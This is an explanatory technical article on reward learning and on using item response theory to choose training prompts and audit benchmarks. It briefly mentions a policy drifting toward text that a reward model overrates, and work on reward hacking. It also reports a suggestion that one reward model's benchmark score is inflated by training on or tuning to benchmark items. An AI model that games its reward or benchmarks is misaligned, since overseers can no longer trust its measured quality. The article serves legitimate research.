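# Choosing training prompts by estimated difficulty and discrimination for reward learning

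## Reward learning and the three choices of training data

Reward learning is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for the behaviour they want. People compare samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements as a numerical score (the reward), and the system is then trained to produce output that scores well. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its standard form for language models with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. This training uses prompts, the questions and instructions that users might type, and each one takes up an annotator's time or a computer's. Researchers therefore try to pick the prompts that are most useful for training, and many of them pick by difficulty. Difficulty has an exact meaning in item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models behind modern standardised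 tests, and several looser meanings in machine learning.

### One prompt through the pipeline

MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 compared pairs of responses, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces two answers to it. One is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The other is 53 words long, and its main point is that the choice depends on personal taste. Both come from language models that can already hold a conversation, because the pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good example answers.

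An annotator reads the two answers and marks the better one, say the short one. The resulting record contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, and a few thousand such records make a preference dataset.

Next comes the reward model. Engineers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that returns a single number, r, for any prompt and response. To connect these numbers to the annotator's choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

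P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' observed choices probable, by minimising a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer. The loss is 0.05 if the model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the other, and 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below.

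The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding ten points to both necklace answers' rewards changes no prediction, so comparisons can determine only differences in reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey for statisticians.

The last stage trains the language model itself, now called the policy. The policy generates new answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because without one it can drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates.

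#### Two shortcuts: DPO and GRPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy without a separate reward model. For any reward function, the policy that best trades off reward against drift takes the starting model's probabilities and scales them up for high-reward answers and down for low-reward ones. An answer's reward can therefore be calculated from how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did, up to an unknown constant for each prompt. That constant is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry loss can train the policy directly. If training has doubled the probability of the short necklace answer and halved that of the long one, the implied reward gap is the logarithm of 4, about 1.4, times a constant that sets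 the strength of the penalty on drift. Each update gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the reward and simplifies the practice stage. PPO needs a second large network to estimate the policy's expected reward on a prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. Each answer's credit is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of around 144,000 questions. The rewards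 can come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic checker, though no checker exists for the necklace example.

### Which comparisons to label

This pipeline requires choosing data at three points, and a rule that suits one choice can be poor for another.

The first choice is what to label. A team can generate as many pairs of answers as it likes, but it can pay people to compare only some of them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that one human comparison costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, so $1,000 buys 769 comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, gives a lower cost of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Fewer than twenty annotators did that work over roughly nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair.

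Labels are scarce, so they should go to informative comparisons, whose outcomes the reward model cannot yet predict and would learn from. If the model already gives one answer a 99% chance of winning, the label will almost always confirm that prediction. If the two answers barely differ in the features that the model scores, the label will be hard to predict, but the model will learn little from it. The comparisons also have to be chosen before anyone has seen their labels. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) recounts that the original RLHF method trained several reward predictors and sent people the comparisons on which their predictions differed most. Using the current model to choose what to label is called active learning.

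Labels are less scarce if an AI judge can supply them. Banerjee's group produced synthetic pairs for one to two cents each by using an AI judge instead of a human annotator. The synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget where they trained on both. An AI judge also did the final scoring, though it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. A team that accepts an AI judge's labels has much less reason to choose carefully which pairs to label.

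### Which labelled pairs to train on

The second choice is which of the labeled data to train on. The immediate benefit of using less is that training takes less compute, and teams often have more data than they need. In the Skywork project, 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of a pool of 16 million, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

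In this setting, an informative pair is one that improves the model's ranking of *other* pairs. The label is now visible, so selection can use it. When the label contradicts the model's ranking, the pair may be exactly what the model needs to learn from, or the annotator may have made a mistake. DPO's weighting does not distinguish between these cases and gives both a large weight.

With DPO, the choice of pairs also determines which prompts the policy trains on, because the method is offline and uses a fixed dataset without sampling new answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that offline methods are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the whole range of answers that any policy might give. Online methods such as PPO, which generate their own answers during training, need less coverage.

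### Which prompts to practise on

The third choice concerns the practice stage of PPO or GRPO. The policy writes answers and a reward model or checker scores them, so nobody labels anything. Generating the answers takes up much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which it took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step. The paper's own tests, on shorter answers, gave 49% and 58%. According to the online RLHF Book, the reinforcement learning stage of one open model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, ran for four weeks on 200 graphics processors.

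So sampled answers are scarce, and a prompt is informative when its answers receive different rewards. In GRPO, if all eight attempts at a problem fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the group average. Every credit is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from a group that took as much compute to generate as any other. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight will contain no right answer about two times in three, while a group of 64 will contain none only about one time in 25. So whether a prompt is worth training on depends partly on how many attempts the trainer can generate.

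The choices can favour different data. A maths problem that the policy always fails is useless for GRPO with a right-or-wrong checker. But two failed attempts at it could make an excellent pair to send to an annotator if one contains a sound idea that the reward model's scores don't reflect.

### What people mean by "difficulty"

At least five measures go by this name, or do its work, in writing on training data.

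| Measure | How to get it | What "hard" means |
|---|---|---|
| IRT difficulty | Fit a statistical model to many respondents' answers to many items | A respondent needs high ability to have an even chance of success |
| Pass rate | Sample one model's answers to a prompt and check them | Few answers are correct |
| Mean reward | Score one model's answers to a prompt and take the average | The average is low |
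| Reward gap | Subtract one response's reward from the other's | The gap is small, a near-tie |
| Annotator disagreement | Ask several people to compare the same pair | The votes split |

In IRT, an item is anything that gets answered, such as a test question, and a respondent is whoever or whatever answers it. IRT difficulty is meant to be a property of the item alone. Pass rate and mean reward depend on both the prompt and the model, and they change as the model trains. Reward gap and annotator disagreement describe a pair of responses, and could be quite different for another pair from the same prompt.

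Pass rate is widely used in policy training, but it is noisier than its users tend to assume. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on 1,023 maths problems and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. When they repeated the measurement, with 8 to 16 sampled answers per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems on either list of hard problems were on both. They project that reaching 90% would take 242 answers per problem, far more than most training runs use to learn from a problem. One way to avoid this sampling is to predict difficulty instead of measuring it. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) does this with a small auxiliary model and reports training up to twice as fast as with prompts drawn at random.

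Mean reward has a different problem. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. So if a reward model trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt gives the necklace question an average reward of 2 and a tax question an average of −1, the training objective didn't determine that difference. It may reflect how hard the questions are, or it may be an accident.

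The measures can disagree about the same prompt, and the necklace question is a likely case. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and Zhang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate disagreement over length, since some people want the detail and others don't. The pair is therefore hard by annotator disagreement, but probably easy by the gap between a reward model's scores. The same researchers trained a model on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. The average predicted gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 where they had strong preferences in opposite directions, which is much closer to a clear win than to a tie. Selecting hard pairs by their small reward gaps would therefore miss many of the pairs that divide people most. Annotators diverged on more than 30% of examples across the two datasets.

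### Discrimination

Besides difficulty, IRT gives each item a discrimination, which measures how sharply the item divides respondents whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below. Most work on prompt selection has no counterpart to this number. Suppose half a class answers each of two exam questions correctly. On the first, nearly all the stronger students succeed and nearly all the weaker ones fail. On the second, the right answers follow no pattern, perhaps because the wording is so muddled that everyone guesses. The questions are equally hard by the count of right answers, but the first has higher discrimination, and only its results help the teacher distinguish stronger students from weaker ones.

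One model's pass rate cannot distinguish a problem at the edge of the model's ability from one whose faulty answer key makes success a matter of chance. The model might solve either one half the time. Distinguishing them requires answers from several respondents of different ability, which is the kind of data IRT uses.

IRT was developed to measure people, and a question that measures a student well may not teach the student much. So a trainer who estimates both numbers for every prompt and keeps the highly discriminating ones of medium difficulty may not be choosing the most useful prompts. Can we use IRT to find the prompts that are informative for labelling, for fitting a reward model or for practice? What happens if the difficulty comes from a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want and is sometimes wrong?

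## Estimating difficulty and discrimination from benchmark answers

Researchers have mostly applied IRT to language models through benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to compare models. A benchmark comes with an answer key, and developers have run dozens or even thousands of models on the popular ones, so the data IRT needs already exist. The purpose is usually to rank models efficiently or to find faulty questions, not to train models. But a trainer who wants to know each prompt's difficulty and discrimination has to estimate them in the same way.

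### From a table of answers to a curve for each item

Estimation starts from a table with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell holds a 1 if the model answered correctly and a 0 if it didn't. The models should differ widely in ability, because equally strong models cannot show which items separate the strong from the weak. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For most of them, it used 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, spread along a public leaderboard with a few extra from each end. Each model ran up to 32 times on each item, so the cells hold success rates instead of single answers.

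If every model gets an item right, the item's difficulty can't be estimated, because any sufficiently low value fits the data equally well. Analysts usually drop such items before going further.

The next step is to choose a formula for the success curve, which gives the probability that a respondent of ability θ answers the item correctly. The four standard formulas build on one another. In them, σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

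| Model | Chance of success | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) | σ(θ − b) | A difficulty b for each item |
| Two-parameter (2PL) | σ(a(θ − b)) | A discrimination a for each item |
| Three-parameter (3PL) | c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)) | A floor c, for lucky guesses |
| Four-parameter (4PL) | c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)) | A ceiling d, for failures that ability cannot prevent |

In the Rasch model, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in position. A respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. The two-parameter model also lets the steepness, a, vary between items. If a is 2, a respondent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and one a unit below succeeds 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item distinguishes the two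 respondents much less well.

The floor matters for multiple-choice questions because a model that knows nothing still gets a four-option question right about a quarter of the time. Without a floor, the fitted curve is too flat or the item is rated easier than it is. With a floor of 0.25, the curve's midpoint, b, marks a 62.5% chance of success instead of 50%.

A ceiling below 1 means that even an arbitrarily strong model will sometimes miss the item. Psychometricians introduced the ceiling to account for careless slips by able students. In a benchmark, it can also mean that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

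### Fixing the scale and fitting the curves

Ability has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference θ − b enters the formula. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination, even though this ranks the best model as the worst. Similarly, adding a constant to every reward in the Bradley–Terry model doesn't change its predictions.

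Analysts fix the scale by convention, usually by setting the panel's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations above the average model in that panel. The same item would get a lower difficulty with a stronger panel. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) also follows the common practice of forbidding negative discriminations, which rules out reversing the scale.

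Fitting means searching for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed table most probable. The loss is the same as in reward-model training. The search can be hard because each item has up to four unknown parameters. Qu and colleagues tested fitting methods on the answers of 2,211 models to six benchmarks, and mirt, a standard statistical package, failed to converge on the four largest. Their algorithm, which splits the problem into a series of simpler matrix factorisations, ran 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest alternative.

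Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, handled benchmark size by splitting each benchmark into blocks of at least 100 items and fitting each block separately. This gave every block its own arbitrary scale. Because the same models had answered all the blocks, the researchers could shift and stretch the scales until the models' abilities lined up across blocks.

#### When difficulty is only the pass rate again

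Sun and colleagues argue that an item's failure rate is a poor measure of its difficulty because it ignores how capable the failing models are. This is a good reason to use IRT in general, but it doesn't apply to the Rasch model they fitted if every model has answered every item equally often. In that case, the answers to an item affect its estimated difficulty only through the number correct. For example, if only the three strongest of 12 models solve one item and only the three weakest solve another, the Rasch model gives both items the same difficulty.

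When every model has answered every item, Rasch difficulties put items in the same order as failure rates and change only the spacing. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) calculates difficulty directly from an item's average score p, as the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) states the matching result for respondents, which is that the data must follow the Rasch model if the total score contains all the information in the answers about a model's ability. IRT improves on counting right answers when different models have answered different items, or when the formula includes discrimination.

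#### Checking the fit

A fitted curve may still describe the data badly. Li and colleagues measured how well their fits reproduced the pattern of correct answers on single items and on pairs of items. Psychometricians consider values below 0.05 on this error measure good and values above 0.10 poor. The error was between 0.04 and 0.07 on their five benchmarks. They ran the same check on tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 project that shrank several benchmarks to about 100 items each, and got values above 360. That project estimated up to 15 separate abilities from only 395 models.

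### Fisher information: how much one answer is worth

Once each item has a curve, Fisher information gives the expected value of one more answer for estimating ability. For a right-or-wrong answer with success probability P, the general formula is

I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / (P(1 − P))

The numerator grows with how fast the chance of success changes as ability changes. The denominator is the variance of the answer, in other words its noise. In the two-parameter model the slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and substituting it gives

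I(θ) = a²P²(1 − P)² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the respondent has an even chance of answering correctly, which is the mathematical reason for choosing items of medium difficulty. But discrimination is squared in the formula, and its effect is often larger.

| Discrimination | Difficulty matches ability | One unit off | Two units off |
|---|---|---|---|
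| a = 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| a = 2 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| a = 4 | 4.0 | 0.28 | 0.005 |

A matched item with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information as 16 matched items with a discrimination of 0.5. Even when its difficulty is a full unit off, it provides almost as much as seven of them. A rule that picks items a model solves half the time would still choose the matched item with the lower discrimination, because the rule uses only P. However, very steep items provide almost no information about respondents far from their difficulty. At a = 4, the curve is so close to a step that a respondent two units away will almost certainly succeed or almost certainly fail.

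Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.25 therefore requires a total of 16, which takes 16 matched items with a = 2 or 256 with a = 0.5. Guessing makes answers less informative because some correct answers are luck. With a guessing floor of 0.25, the information in a matched item with a = 2 falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

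The formula assumes a fixed ability and contains no term for how much a model would improve by training on the item.

### Ranking models with fewer items

The main use of Fisher information is computerised adaptive testing, which human examinations have used for decades. The test starts from a guess at the respondent's ability and selects the item with the most information at that ability. It updates the estimate from the answer and repeats until the standard error is small enough. A strong model therefore soon gets hard questions and doesn't have to answer hundreds of easy ones.

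Li and colleagues built such a test, called ATLAS, from the answers of more than 3,000 models. Their bank holds 5,600 items from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. ATLAS gave each model an average of 41 items, and its ability estimates differed from those based on the full bank by 0.157 on average. The average difference was 0.240 for 100 random items and 0.198 for the 97 items from tinyBenchmarks. ATLAS had almost no advantage in predicting the percentage of right answers on the full benchmark, so its main benefit was using fewer items. Its average error on that percentage was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for tinyBenchmarks and 2.4 for the random items.

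Balkır and colleagues extended the method to tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. They replaced the right-or-wrong outcome with a continuous score that is noisiest around the middle of its range. Their procedure also stops testing two models as soon as it is confident which is better. It used 2% of the items, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with the full results, 0.13 higher than rankings from the same amount of testing on random items. The 2% excludes the initial work of estimating item difficulties, which requires many models to answer every item. The researchers calculate that the savings make up for this work after about 70 evaluations.

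#### Safety benchmarks, where a few items do most of the work

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a success. On three of them, most items had low discrimination and a small number had very high discrimination. The most striking case is AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 prompts that ask for harmful or prohibited content. Six adaptively chosen items ranked ten new models almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items.

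Random selection had caught up with the adaptive test by about 50 items. The researchers think this happened because AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating items, so the adaptive test soon runs out of them while a random sample begins to include some by chance.

The adaptive method brought no lasting advantage on two other benchmarks. For HarmBench, 17 random items did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones (0.92 against 0.90). For SafetyBench, a random sample reached 0.90 with around 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000. One possible reason is that only 19 models were available to estimate the parameters of SafetyBench's 11,435 items. With so few models, many discrimination estimates will be too high by chance, and a rule that selects the highest estimates will tend to pick those items. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating the parameters as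 intrinsic properties of the items, since they describe how the items behave for one set of models.

#### One ability or several

All these formulas place every model on a single scale from weak to strong. But a model can be good at programming and bad at medicine, or refuse direct harmful requests and still comply with disguised ones. If a single scale can't capture these differences, an item that tests a separate skill gets a low discrimination estimate because success on it doesn't track general ability, even though the item may be good.

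*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) describes each model by one general ability and three further ones, and each item by its weights on those abilities. The data cover 65 models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks. From a new model's answers to 16 adaptively chosen items, the method predicted its accuracy on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. When all the items had to be chosen in advance, the simpler two-parameter model, which uses a single ability, did about as well with fewer than 32 items. A general ability therefore seems to explain much of a model's performance, and the extra ones help once there are enough answers to estimate them.

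#### Predicting parameters from the text of an item

A new training prompt has no recorded model answers from which to estimate its difficulty and discrimination. Estimating them from its wording would be convenient, but benchmark research offers little evidence on whether this works. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained PSN-IRT, a pair of neural networks, to produce four-parameter IRT estimates for 12 models and 41,871 items. The item network normally receives only an arbitrary identifier for each item. When the researchers replaced the identifier with a numerical representation of the item's text, the share of answers the system predicted correctly fell from 80.0% to 78.1%. They suggest that similarly worded questions can have quite different measurement properties, which is plausible because changing one number can turn a routine sum into a hard one.

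The experiment changed only how the network identified items whose answers it was already fitting, so it doesn't show whether text can predict the parameters of an item that no model has answered. Without text, though, PSN-IRT needs retraining whenever somebody adds an item.

### Few respondents and unstable parameters

A school examination may have tens of thousands of candidates, but Truong and colleagues point out that benchmark tables often have fewer than 100 models, many of which share training data and architecture. Two models with the same ancestor make the same mistakes, so the second adds little evidence. Truong and colleagues looked for faulty questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. More of the 50 most suspicious questions turned out to be faulty when they used more models and when the models came from more organisations. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at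 least ten organisations.

The panel also goes out of date. Li and colleagues estimated item parameters for one science benchmark from models released before May 2024, then used those parameters to test later models. With their strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when old and new models were mixed. That error is tolerable for ranking models, but a policy changes during training and may not resemble any earlier model.

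Whether a panel of models is large enough depends on how many parameters it is used to estimate. Sun and colleagues found that their difficulty estimates barely changed when they left out any one of their 12 models, but they estimated only one number per item and had up to 32 attempts from each model. Zhou and colleagues also used 12 models, but they estimated four numbers per item from a single right-or-wrong result per model. Twelve such results can form only 4,096 different patterns, so most of the 41,871 items must share a pattern with other items and can't be distinguished using these data. When Zhou and colleagues refitted their system on random subsets of the items, the new parameters correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.82 for discrimination and 0.74 to 0.95 for difficulty, where 1 would mean perfect stability.

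Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination, so it magnifies errors in the discrimination estimate. If an item's true discrimination is 1 but its estimate is 1.5, its estimated information is 2.25 times the true value when its difficulty matches the respondent's ability.

#### What happens when the uncertainty is included

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, examined how certain the estimates are for 29,309 items from the same data. The method averages each item's Fisher information over a normal distribution of plausible difficulties, whereas the usual procedure uses only the single best estimate of difficulty.

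The plug-in calculation put 44% of items at practically zero information for a model of median ability, and 88% for the strongest model. Averaging reduced these shares to 0% and 6.5%. A hypothetical item shows why. With a discrimination of 4 and an estimated difficulty two units above the model's ability, its information is 0.005 according to the table above. But if its true difficulty is equally likely to be equal to the model's ability or four units above it, its information is either 4 or almost zero, so the expected information is about 2.

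The ranking of the items also changed. The rank correlation between the two ways of calculating information was 0.28 for fairly weak models and −0.40 for fairly strong ones, so for strong models the items that ranked high by one method tended to rank low by the other. An item selector could therefore pick very different items depending on whether it accounts for uncertainty.

Averaged selection beat plug-in selection in eight of ten tests of how well a small subset of items reproduced the full ranking of models, but neither reliably beat choosing items at random. With 1,000 items, for example, ranking the models by their accuracy on the subset gave an agreement of 0.69 for plug-in selection, 0.87 for averaged selection and about 0.89 for random items. Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the target ranking, which came from the same fitted model and which almost any decent sample could recover.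 Zhou and colleagues used an outside standard, people's votes in head-to-head comparisons of models, and their selected items agreed with those votes better than the full benchmarks did.

The paper also reports that the method could confidently order only two of the 66 pairs among the 12 models, which is harder to accept. The models include both Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and DeepSeek-V3. With 29,309 independent items, the sampling error in a model's plain accuracy would be at most 0.3 percentage points, so the bell curves for ability are probably too wide. The analysis also treats every discrimination as exactly known, which ignores some uncertainty and by itself would make the curves too narrow. Mandujano Reyes tried letting discrimination and difficulty vary together, but the resulting predictions were badly calibrated.

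### When a wrong answer key passes for a hard item

A benchmark's answer key is occasionally wrong, which makes cells of the table wrong too. Suppose 12 models each choose the better of two responses. On a truly hard item, only the three strongest models choose correctly. On another item, the key marks the worse response as better. The six strongest models pick the better response and all get a 0. The six weakest guess, and three of them match the key by chance.

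Three of the 12 models succeed on each item, so the Rasch model gives both the same difficulty. The two-parameter model also takes into account that success on the second item doesn't rise with ability. But if negative discriminations are forbidden, its closest fit is an almost flat curve at 25%. With a discrimination of 0.1, that curve requires a difficulty of about 11, far above the ability of any model in the panel, so the item with the mistaken answer key is estimated to be extraordinarily hard.

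Low discrimination is a warning sign, but muddled questions and items that test an unrelated skill produce it too. A more specific sign is that stronger models do worse on an item. Truong and colleagues use the simplest form of this check. Under the Rasch model, no two items should correlate negatively, so they flag items whose answers correlate negatively with the rest. They had experts examine the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of those in a single benchmark had real faults. Some were grading errors, such as a GSM8K question whose checker accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". One AIR-Bench prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that took it to mean the animal got better safety scores than models that understood the slang.

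#### The forced-ceiling test

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys on a larger scale and included benchmarks that researchers use to grade reward models. Their table covers 114 models from 2023 to 2026, six of them reward models, and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, ask which of two or more responses is best. The others are GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of the maths benchmarks MATH and GSM8K. To limit duplication, they included no two models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlate at 0.8 or more.

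They dropped items on which all the generative models had the same result, as well as a few with tied or invalid results, which left 19,164. Bad items could distort the ability scale, so they first fitted it on the 16,300 items where success was clearly associated with doing well on the rest of the same subset. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted a four-parameter curve to each item separately. To test the fit, they hid 10% of the answers, refitted and predicted the hidden ones. The average loss was 0.271, compared with 0.339 when predicting from each item's success rate alone.

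The estimated ceiling was a poor way to identify items with wrong keys. Such an item should have a ceiling near zero, since the strongest models never match its key, but one mislabelled item from RewardBench 2 had a ceiling of 0.73. The estimate was almost exactly 1 for 12,357 items, so it couldn't be used to rank them, and the search sometimes stopped at a poor solution.

Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1, so that success rises with ability, and once with it forced to 0, so that success falls with ability. Their score is the difference in how well the two curves fit the answers. A hard item with a correct answer key fits the rising curve better because the few models that solve it are strong, while an item with a wrong key fits the falling curve better. The falling curve was the better fit for 874 items, about 5% of the total.

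GPT-5.4 reviewed the arguments that strong models gave for and against each answer key to check whether these were real errors. The table shows the share of top-ranked items that GPT-5.4 judged mislabelled, excluding those it considered a matter of taste.

| Way of ranking suspicious items | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling test | 98% | 95% |
| Failures among the ten ablest models | 89% | 91.5% |
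| Low discrimination in a two-parameter fit | 95% | 72.5% |
| Overall failure rate | 80% | 73.5% |

Low discrimination works well for the most blatant cases but gets worse further down the ranking, and over the top 200 items it is no better than counting failures. Counting only the failures of the ten most capable models does nearly as well as the forced-ceiling test and is much simpler, but it requires knowing which models those are. The forced-ceiling test does worse with fewer models, falling from 98% for the top 100 items to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. With seven models, counting failures did better.

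The percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgement, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking. But if strong models share a mistaken belief, they will reject a correct key and the reviewer will probably side with them. Land and Bikel found a likely example in GPQA Diamond. They assumed its keys were correct because experts had checked them, but the test still flagged six of its 165 items. On these six, weak models answered almost at random while strong ones chose the same attractive wrong answer. A wrong key would produce the same pattern of answers, so someone has to read the question to tell the two cases apart.

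#### Where the errors are, and a reward model that agrees with them

The test flagged under 1% of the GSM8K items, but 21% of the RewardBench 2 items that test precise instructions and 32% of the hardest chat items in RM-Bench. Many of the errors come from mechanical rules for deciding which response is better. RM-Bench makes the bad answer by inserting a factual error into a good one, then varies the style. Its hardest version pairs a terse correct answer with a detailed flawed one, and the correct answer can be so terse that the flawed one is more useful. Other errors carried over from older datasets, and some items have no single best answer.

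Developers use these benchmarks to choose reward models, so errors in them can favor the wrong model. Most of the six reward models agreed with the flagged keys about as often as ordinary language models did. The exception was Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, a model from the Skywork curation project that scores highly on RewardBench 2. It matched 78% of the flagged keys on preference items, compared with 38% for its peers.

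A model that only judged responses well would disagree with most of these keys. Land and Bikel suggest that the benchmark items, or very similar ones, may have accidentally entered the model's very large training mixture, or that its developers may have tuned their data and choice of model to the public benchmarks. In either case, its leaderboard score would overestimate its judgement. We cannot tell from the pattern of answers which happened, and Skywork has not released the training data needed to check directly.

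## Applying item response theory to preference comparisons

Benchmark answers are marked right or wrong against an answer key. Preference comparisons usually have no key, and the data are annotators' choices between two responses. Even so, the Bradley–Terry model of such choices uses the same logistic curve as the Rasch model, and statisticians can derive one from the other. In the derivation, a prompt's discrimination carries over from test answers to comparisons, but its difficulty does not.

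### From test questions to comparisons

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) gives two derivations of the model. In the first, from the psychometrician David Andrich, two candidates take the same test, and we count only the occasions when exactly one of them passes. For preference data, the prompt is the test, the two responses are the candidates, and a response passes if it meets the annotator's standard.

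Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and the prompt has a difficulty of 0.5. Under the Rasch model, the better response passes 62% of the time and the worse one 38%. Only the better response passes in 39% of cases, and only the worse one in 14%. So when exactly one passes, it is the better one 73% of the time, which is the Bradley–Terry probability for a reward gap of 1. Raising the prompt's difficulty from here makes it less common for exactly one to pass, but doesn't change the odds that it is the better one. At a difficulty of 3, the 39% and 14% fall to 11% and 4%, and the better response still accounts for 73% of the cases where exactly one passes.

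Repeating the calculation with the two-parameter model gives

P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(a(r1 − r2))

where a is the prompt's discrimination. The difficulty has cancelled out again, while the discrimination remains as the slope. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets this slope to 1 for every prompt.

The second derivation treats the rival response as the test item. In the two-parameter curve, σ(a(θ − b)), the first response's reward replaces the ability θ, and the rival's reward replaces the difficulty b. The same response therefore faces a harder item when its rival is better.

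One slope probably does not fit all prompts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that some domains are harder to evaluate than others, and compares using a single Bradley–Terry scale for all of them to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Researchers who simulate annotators often write the slope as 1 divided by a temperature. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every gap, so a pair that the simulated annotator labels correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives every pair its own scaling parameter in the training loss. That parameter helps train the reward function but does not estimate how noisy the pair's labels are, so we can't read it as a discrimination.

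Preference data are also sparser than a benchmark table. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot arena where 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. That is too little data to estimate a separate reward for each response. Reward models instead calculate the reward from features of the text, so a label on one pair can affect the predictions for others.

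### Respondents and items in preference data

IRT needs something that answers and something to be answered, and preference data offer several candidates for each.

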